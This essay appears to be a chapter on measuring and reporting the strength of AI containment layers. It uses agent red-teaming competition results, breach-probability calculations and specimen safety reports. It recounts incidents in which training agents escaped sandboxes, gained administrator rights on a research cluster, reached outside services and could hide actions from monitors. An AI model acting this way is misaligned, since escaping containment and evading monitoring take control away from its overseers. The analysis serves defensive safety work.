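In 2025, the security company Gray Swan hosted a month-long public competition in which almost 2,000 people tried to make AI agents break their own rules in 44 simulated settings. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models and over 62,000 successes. The successes were policy violations, such as disclosing another patient's medical records, and not sandbox escapes. They are relevant to a containment stack if one of its layers is an AI model, such as a monitor that reviews an agent's commands.

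The competition's success rate depends on how it is measured. Participants succeeded in about 3.4% of attempts, or one in 29. The paper's main measure divides successes by user sessions instead, which gives 12.7% overall, 5.7% for attacks typed directly into the chat, and 27.1% for instructions hidden in data that the agent would read. Every model failed at least once on every type of violation that participants tried to cause, so the rate is 100% if the measure is only whether anyone ever succeeded.

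The researchers then selected 4,700 successful attacks and replayed them against 19 models. The models broke their rules on 20% to 60% of the target behaviours with one query per behaviour, and most approached 100% with ten. Nearly all the agents failed on most behaviours within 10 to 100 queries. The attacks also worked on two models that had not been in the competition.

Those 10 to 100 queries do not include the 1.8 million attempts participants had already made to find attacks that work. An attacker who starts with those attacks has a much higher breach rate than an equally capable attacker who starts from nothing. Publishing working attacks can therefore raise h without any improvement in AI models.

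Retries helped much more here than on SandboxEscapeBench, where extra runs of the same model added little. The collection contained more than 100 attacks per behaviour on average, so new queries could test new ideas, whereas repeated runs of one model may keep trying the same few.

Benchmarks built from successful attacks can also make strong defences look better than they are. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a later competition, whose benchmark has up to nine successful attacks for each combination of model and behaviour. Far fewer attacks succeeded against the more robust models, so most of the benchmark consists of attacks on weaker models. A robust model may score well partly because the benchmark contains few attacks that worked against models like it.

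### Effort that other people will choose

Even a perfect forecast of capability would leave future effort unknown. Littlewood and colleagues describe breaches over time as the result of two random processes, one for how breaches depend on effort and one for how much effort attackers make as time passes. They studied only the first, partly because the second is hard to know and depends on where people use the system. An engineer who tests a container today has the same problem, because other people will decide next year's token budgets, run lengths and numbers of parallel agents.

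The effort put into escape attempts can change quickly. Marchand and colleagues raised their token budget per run fortyfold between two rounds of tests a few months apart. Many of the earlier runs cost about $1, so an attacker could make a thousand similar attempts for about $1,000.

AISI expects performance on its simulated network attacks to keep improving beyond 100 million tokens, and finds that recent models benefit most from larger token budgets. Results from an older model may therefore understate how much a newer one would gain from the same increase.

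Running agents in parallel can increase effort even faster. The formula treats 1,200 short attacks as equivalent to one attack 1,200 times as long, which Littlewood and colleagues doubted was realistic. Agents may do better than the formula predicts if they share what they learn, or worse if they all try the same thing.

Operators have more control over effort when the attacker is their own agent. They can limit its tokens, the length of its runs and the number of copies, and they can stop it when they notice an attack. But limiting each run doesn't limit the total effort if agents can share discoveries between runs. Stopping an attack also depends on people acting on warnings. According to Green, an OpenAI team saw an agent posting on the message board in late May and did nothing. OpenAI acted only in early July, when the agents' traffic crashed the package service. The delay gave the agents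 more than a month of extra effort.

### Defenders with the same models

The calculations so far assume that attackers improve while the layer stays the same. But defenders can also use AI models to find and fix flaws, and each fix can lower h. AISI reports that defenders have made significant advances in finding vulnerabilities with recent models, and the NCSC has published advice on using models this way.

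Suppose a layer has one flaw, which the defender and the attacker would both find at the same rate h. The defender searches first, with effort D, and fixes the flaw if the search succeeds. The attacker then spends effort e. The probability of a breach is

exp(−h × D) × [1 − exp(−h × e)]

The first factor is the chance that the defender misses the flaw, and the second is the chance that the attacker then finds it. The worst case is an intermediate value of h, because the defender almost certainly finds the flaw first if h is very high, and probably neither side finds it if h is very low. When both sides put in the same effort, the probability can't exceed 25%, whatever the value of h. When the defender puts in ten times the attacker's effort, it can't exceed 3.5%.

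If a more capable model raises h equally for both sides, these limits don't change. The earlier table's figures may therefore be far too pessimistic for an operator who keeps testing and repairing a layer with the best available models.

However, these limits depend on some favourable assumptions. With ten such flaws, each found independently, the 3.5% limit becomes about 30%. If the attacker has a better model and finds the flaw at twice the defender's rate, the limit for one flaw rises from 3.5% to 6.7%. An operator containing its own model can usually test the stack with that model first, but the companies that write the stack's software may not have access to the model. Fixing most of the flaws may also achieve little. If one flaw accounts for 90% of a layer's total breach rate, fixing the other nine lowers that rate by only 10%.

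Progress in AI may help less when the layer is a model that has to resist manipulation. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* found only a limited correlation between a model's capability and its resistance to attack. The models it tested date from 2025 or earlier, and some newer ones seem much more resistant. Claude Opus 4.7, for example, did far better against repeated attacks on a later Gray Swan benchmark, though the two tests are not directly comparable.

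The calculation also assumes that defenders install a working fix before the attack. Better tools for finding flaws can't lower h if defenders leave known flaws unfixed. Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, recounts that OpenAI rebuilt the compromised package server in July without patching a Linux kernel flaw that had been public for weeks. By 19 July, agents had administrator rights on an OpenAI research cluster.

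OpenAI later removed the package service, which closed that route completely. But in September, Green reports, OpenAI paused further reinforcement learning on its latest internal model after an agent reached an outside chatbot, so some other route out had either remained open or appeared since July.

One more incident can't show whether the fixes lowered h, because the model had changed and nobody has published how much effort the agents put in before and after the fixes. To measure the effect of the fixes, OpenAI would have to run the same agents, with the same budget, against copies of the old and new environments.

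## How to report barrier strength and use it in decisions

When an operator has run one model in a containment stack for months and wants to run a more capable one there, someone has to decide whether the stack is good enough for the new model. Three US agencies published voluntary guidance on such decisions in October 2026. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* ("SI" is the agencies' abbreviation for superintelligence), an organisation's senior leaders should accept the level of risk before any training run, evaluation or deployment begins or restarts.

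### Two reports on one stack

The leaders might receive a report that gives the stack's escape probability as 1 in a million. They can't tell from that figure whether it is per run or per year, or whether someone simply multiplied three per-layer estimates of 1 in 100. They also can't tell which model the testers used, so they don't know whether the figure applies to the new model.

Claims without a number can be just as hard to use. CrowdStrike's *Secure Agent Harness Execution* describes "seven independent control layers" and states that none of the company's own attacking agents has escaped so far. A reader needs the number of attempts to turn that record into a bound. Ten independent failed attempts give an upper bound of 26% on the probability of escape per attempt, and 10,000 give 0.03%. The claim that the layers are independent also needs evidence, such as results for the same attackers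 against each of the seven layers.

The table is a specimen of a more useful report. All its numbers are invented.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | May Model B run in the stack that now holds Model A? |
| Layer tested | Virtual machine, with the versions and settings in the attached file |
| Attacker | Model B with its safeguards off, told to escape, starting with everything a breached container would give it |
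| Effort | 20 million tokens per run, no communication between runs |
| Date | 2–6 November 2026 |
| Control test | 46 successes in 50 runs on copies with a planted flaw |
| First round | 2 breaches in 600 runs, both through the same wrong setting |
| Second round, after the fix | 0 breaches in 600 runs |
| 95% upper bound | 0.5% per run if the runs are independent; 9.5% per approach if only the 30 approaches the agent tried count as separate attempts |
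| Known shared components | One administrator account controls both the virtual machine and the network filter |
| Not tested | Hardware attacks, persuading staff, agents that share discoveries |
| Void if | The model, the settings or any software version changes; the token budget rises; agents can communicate; someone publishes a flaw in a listed component; 90 days pass |

The control test shows that the agent was attempting the task and that the scoring worked. Without it, 600 failures could mean that Model B refused the task or that the checker missed its breaches. The report keeps the first round because the leaders may not trust the fix. If they assume the fix changed nothing, they have 2 breaches in 1,200 runs, which again gives a bound of about 0.5%.

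At 0.5% per run, the chance of at least one breach of the virtual machine is about 5% in ten runs and 63% in 200. The leaders might therefore allow ten supervised runs and refuse 200 unattended ones. Both probabilities assume that Model B tries to escape in every run, so they are too high if it rarely tries.

This result should not be multiplied by the network filter's, because the two layers share an administrator account and may not fail independently. The leaders can claim at most that the stack is as strong as the strongest single layer that every escape route must pass through.

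### When a result expires

An estimate can become invalid even if the operator changes nothing. While testing its defences, OpenAI found a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data-compression program. Diario TI's *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados* (2026) reports that Brotli's maintainers released corrected versions on 21 October 2026. Node.js, which includes Brotli and runs much of the web's software, released updates the same day. The next day, researchers at the security company Imperva reported a working attack on a version of Node.js without the fix. If an operator had tested a stack containing that version in early October and left it unchanged, the test would have been out of date within three weeks.

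To apply the condition about published flaws, the operator needs a complete list of the stack's components and someone to check it against new security notices. The 90-day limit is a cruder safeguard against changes that nobody notices.

Settings can also drift. Anthropic now asks its outside evaluators to verify the sandbox's configuration before every evaluation. The US guidance advises operators to check that monitors, network allowlists, shutdown mechanisms and other containment layers work before restarting agents after an incident. These checks can confirm that the stack still matches the one that was tested, but if it has changed, they don't provide a new breach probability.

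### Curves, bounds and rankings

The specimen gives an upper bound, which is only one of the forms a result can take.

| Form | What it can support | What it cannot support |
|---|---|---|
| Breach curve over effort | A limit on tokens or run length for the tested attacker | Claims about budgets above the largest tested |
| Upper bound for a named attacker | A decision to let that attacker make a stated number of runs | Claims about stronger attackers |
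| Ranking of configurations | A choice between the configurations | A claim that the best one is good enough |
| Ordinal grade | A check that a required kind of control exists | Any probability |

A breach curve is the most informative of these if the operator can control the agent's effort. Suppose an agent breaches a layer in 1 of 200 runs with a million tokens, 12 of 200 with ten million and 50 of 200 with 100 million. The operator can see how much a cap of one million tokens would lower the risk. To estimate the risk at a billion tokens, the operator would have to extend the curve with an assumption, such as a constant breach rate per token.

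A ranking of configurations can be correct even when the absolute breach rates are wrong. Suppose a checker records breaches by the same agent in 4 of 200 runs of configuration A and 24 of 200 runs of configuration B. If the checker missed half the breaches in each, the true counts would be about 8 and 48, and A would still be better. But the ranking may not hold for a stronger agent, which might breach both every time or find a flaw that only A has. A ranking from a simulation is weaker evidence, because it may only reflect the equations that its designers chose, as in Ozer and colleagues' model.

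### Grades

An ordinal grade ranks barriers without measuring how much stronger one is than another. The *Agent Sandbox Taxonomy (AST)*, published in March 2026, grades sandboxes ordinally across seven "layers": compute isolation, resource limits, the file system, the network, credentials, control of the agent's actions, and logging. Some of these, such as logging, are not barriers, so the taxonomy's layers are not the same as containment layers.

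TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, by the chief executive of the software company Coder, explains the scale for strength:

| Grade | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 0 | No enforcement |
| 1 | The contained program can ignore the control |
| 2 | Software enforces the control, but an operator could reconfigure it |
| 3 | The kernel enforces the control, and nobody can undo it once it is applied |
| 4 | The protected resource does not exist inside the sandbox |

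The grades make omissions easy to see. The taxonomy counts the threat of data theft as addressed only if the file system, network and credentials all have a grade of at least 2. A TechRadar article tried to grade OpenAI's environment from public accounts of the July incident. It put the network at 2 and credentials at 0 or 1, but found nothing to base a grade on for resource limits or the file system. For compute isolation, it found only the description "highly isolated". An operator could use the same list to ask a supplier for the missing facts.

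The definitions of the strength grades describe the kind of mechanism a control uses, although the blog georgebuilds explains strength as how hard the control is to bypass. TechRadar lists small virtual machines as an example of grade 4, but OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* (October 2026) includes the heading "Escaping hardened virtual machines" under its red-teaming agents' findings. A barrier can have the highest grade and still fail against a strong agent. Most of the taxonomy's published grades also come from product documentation rather than tests.

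For a stack of several products, the taxonomy takes the highest grade in each layer. This assumes that the strongest control covers every route and that adding a product never weakens another. Neither assumption held for Claude Cowork. Anthropic moved some of the agent's tool servers out of the virtual machine and onto the user's computer, so the virtual machine doesn't isolate them. The virtual machine also prevented customers' security software from monitoring activity inside it.

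Averaging the grades is worse, because the result depends on which numbers are used to label them. A stack with grades 4 and 1 averages 2.5, and a stack with two 3s averages 3, so the second looks better. If the taxonomy's designers had labeled the top grade 10 instead of 4, every barrier would be in the same order, but the averages would be 5.5 and 3, and the first stack would look better. Multiplying the grades has the same problem, since the products change from 4 and 9 to 10 and 9.

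An average grade wouldn't be meaningful even with a measured breach probability for each grade, because it doesn't reflect those probabilities or how the layers are combined. Suppose the probability is 1 at grade 0, 0.3 at grade 2 and 0.001 at grade 4, and breaches are independent. A pair of layers with grades 4 and 0 has the same average as a pair of 2s. If an attacker has to breach both layers, the chance of escape is 0.1% for the first pair and 9% for the second. If breaching either layer is enough, it is 100% for the first pair and 51% for the second.

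*Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the US research organisation RAND, defines five security levels for protecting a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Each level corresponds to a class of attacker, from amateurs at the first to the highest-priority operations of the most capable states at the fifth. TechRadar points out that the levels concern theft from an AI company, not whether a sandbox holds an agent.

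Naming the attacker brings a grade closer to p(c, e), since it partly fixes the capability c. The grade is still ordinal, because a rise from level 3 to level 4 doesn't reduce the breach probability by any known factor. AI agents also fit poorly into attacker classes designed for people and organisations. An agent may find software flaws as well as a professional does and easily make thousands of attempts, but have no accomplice inside the company. An operator could instead define the classes for containment by tested models and token budgets, and would then need to support each grade with a breach rate or an upper bound on it.

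### Whether to state a probability

An operator who runs the model without estimating the chance of escape is still acting as if that chance were below some limit. Suppose the runs are worth $2 million to the operator and an escape would cost $400 million. Running the model is then worthwhile only if the chance of escape over all the runs is below 2/400, or 0.5%.

Reviewers can challenge an explicit range. If the engineers' range is 0.01% to 0.1%, a reviewer who wants to stop the project has to show that the range is wrong or that an escape would do more damage than estimated. If the range is 0.1% to 2%, the decision depends on assumptions that the tests haven't settled. The operator can then gather more evidence or raise the break-even probability by reducing the possible damage.

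In 2024, Anthropic published sketches of safety cases, which are structured arguments, with evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated setting. It wrote that a safety case should support a conclusion, "ideally a bound on the probability of catastrophe" from training or deploying the system. Anthropic considered a mathematical guarantee of real-world safety probably infeasible, so the bound would depend on evidence and judgement.

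Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, argues that AI companies should release early risk commitments with limited justification and keep revising them, since rigorous methods could take decades to mature. He suggests that critics look at how often a company revises its framework and whether it lists and resolves its open questions. Karnofsky is writing about commitments to act when a model reaches a certain capability, but his argument could also apply to publishing a first, wide range for a barrier's strength, as long as the operator does revise it.

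The main objection to quantifying barrier strength is false precision. *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) criticises AI companies for setting quantitative thresholds without rigorous justification, and argues that red-teaming has basic limits that can undermine a safety assessment. After 100 failed attempts to breach a layer, for example, the estimated chance of a breach in the next 1,000 attempts could be 5% or almost 100%, depending on the statistical assumptions. Someone who needs a figure below 10% can get one from the same data by choosing the favourable assumption.

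Developers often have a reason to choose a small escape probability. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the "great cost and delays" of meeting the company's new security standards, and a small probability can end such a delay. The number is also easier to repeat than its conditions, and people who see only "0.5%" may apply it to next year's model.

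These objections are very strong against a single escape probability for a whole stack, especially one calculated by multiplying layer probabilities. They matter less when engineers use a range to check whether a decision depends on a doubtful assumption, or to choose what to test next. Comparing two configurations under the same attack is still useful, because many errors affect both results equally. A high measured breach rate is a good reason to keep a model out of a stack, but a low rate isn't enough to justify letting it in without evidence about the untested routes.

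### How OpenAI and Anthropic argue for containment

Both companies changed how they justify containment after the incidents of July 2026. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, calls for structured safety documentation, ideally a safety case, before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

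Safety cases for AI were still new as a basis for decisions. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) recommended them to companies and regulators but also discussed what had to happen before they could substantially inform decisions. The specimen report for the hypothetical Model B would be evidence for one claim in a safety case, that the virtual machine holds this model at this budget. Claims about monitoring, the model's propensity to escape and the harm an escape could do would need separate support.

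Under OpenAI's guidelines, several senior managers would review the safety case and each could veto the run, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* adds that developers should repeatedly attack their sandboxes and networks using checkpoints (saved versions of the model in training) and test every service the model could touch. Using checkpoints would keep the tested attacker close to the model the barriers have to contain. The guidelines also include blocking thresholds for how often a model recognises that it is being tested, but these apply to the model rather than the barriers.

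In the tests that OpenAI described in October, teams of agents with access to code and configuration details attacked isolated copies of its infrastructure. Diario TI reports that the agents used hundreds of billions of tokens and found fewer flaws as the campaign went on. At 100 million tokens per run, 200 billion tokens would be enough for 2,000 runs. If 2,000 independent runs against the repaired system had all failed, the rule of three would give an upper bound of 0.15% on those agents' chance of success per run.

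OpenAI summed up the result in words instead. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*, the company found no way onto the internet that its agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding what they did. Difficult routes may still exist, as may easy ones that the monitors would notice. The agents had reached the internet during the campaign through flaws that OpenAI then repaired. The falling number of discoveries is encouraging, but it could mean either that few flaws remain or that these agents can't find the ones that do. OpenAI expects future models to find flaws that are unknown today.

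The AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems in a pilot review earlier in 2026. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that neither organisation had verified the fixes. A safety case that relies on a repair should therefore state who tested the repair.

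Anthropic acknowledged that the environments in its incidents had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration. It now asks outside evaluators to have the model under test examine the sandbox's configuration and then try to escape, ideally inside a second sandbox. The model must stop and report if it succeeds. Since an evaluation may involve thousands of runs, Anthropic recommends doing this test at length beforehand. Evaluators who recorded the test's runs, tokens and successful escapes would have most of the information in the specimen report, for the model and configuration being evaluated.

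Neither company appears to have published an escape probability for a container, virtual machine or network filter, or a numerical limit that such a barrier must meet. Anthropic does publish rates for defences that involve a model. For example, it reports that Claude Code's auto mode catches roughly 83% of overeager actions before they happen.

OpenAI states its standards in words rather than numbers, and some are easier to check than others. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) asks whether the combined protections are "sufficient" for a model's capabilities and access. Reviewers can disagree indefinitely about whether safeguards meet either standard. According to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI goes offline; agents still talk via CPU cache*, OpenAI also holds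 that it must "always" be able to prevent unauthorised access to the live internet. One escape could show that OpenAI had failed to meet this standard, but no number of tests could prove that it had met it.

The August requirement is more practical because engineers can check it without estimating any probabilities. OpenAI designed its network controls so that compromising one workload or service isn't enough to reach the internet. In a fault tree, this means that every minimal cut set has at least two members.

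Most of the numbers OpenAI has published about its safeguards are response times. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes a replay of the July incident in which the new monitoring raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. OpenAI can now stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. These times limit the effort an attacker can spend after a breach, but only if someone gives the order. During the September incident, monitoring flagged the agent within 15 minutes and a person began a review three minutes later. The run should have stopped automatically but did not, and staff cancelled it about two and a half hours later.

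By December 2026, OpenAI's leaders were also proposing common standards under which companies would prove their safeguards adequate each time a model was about to cross a numerical capability threshold. The thresholds would rely partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist conceded that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. An operator could use such a threshold to decide when to retest a stack, but would still need a separate standard for deciding whether the stack had passed.
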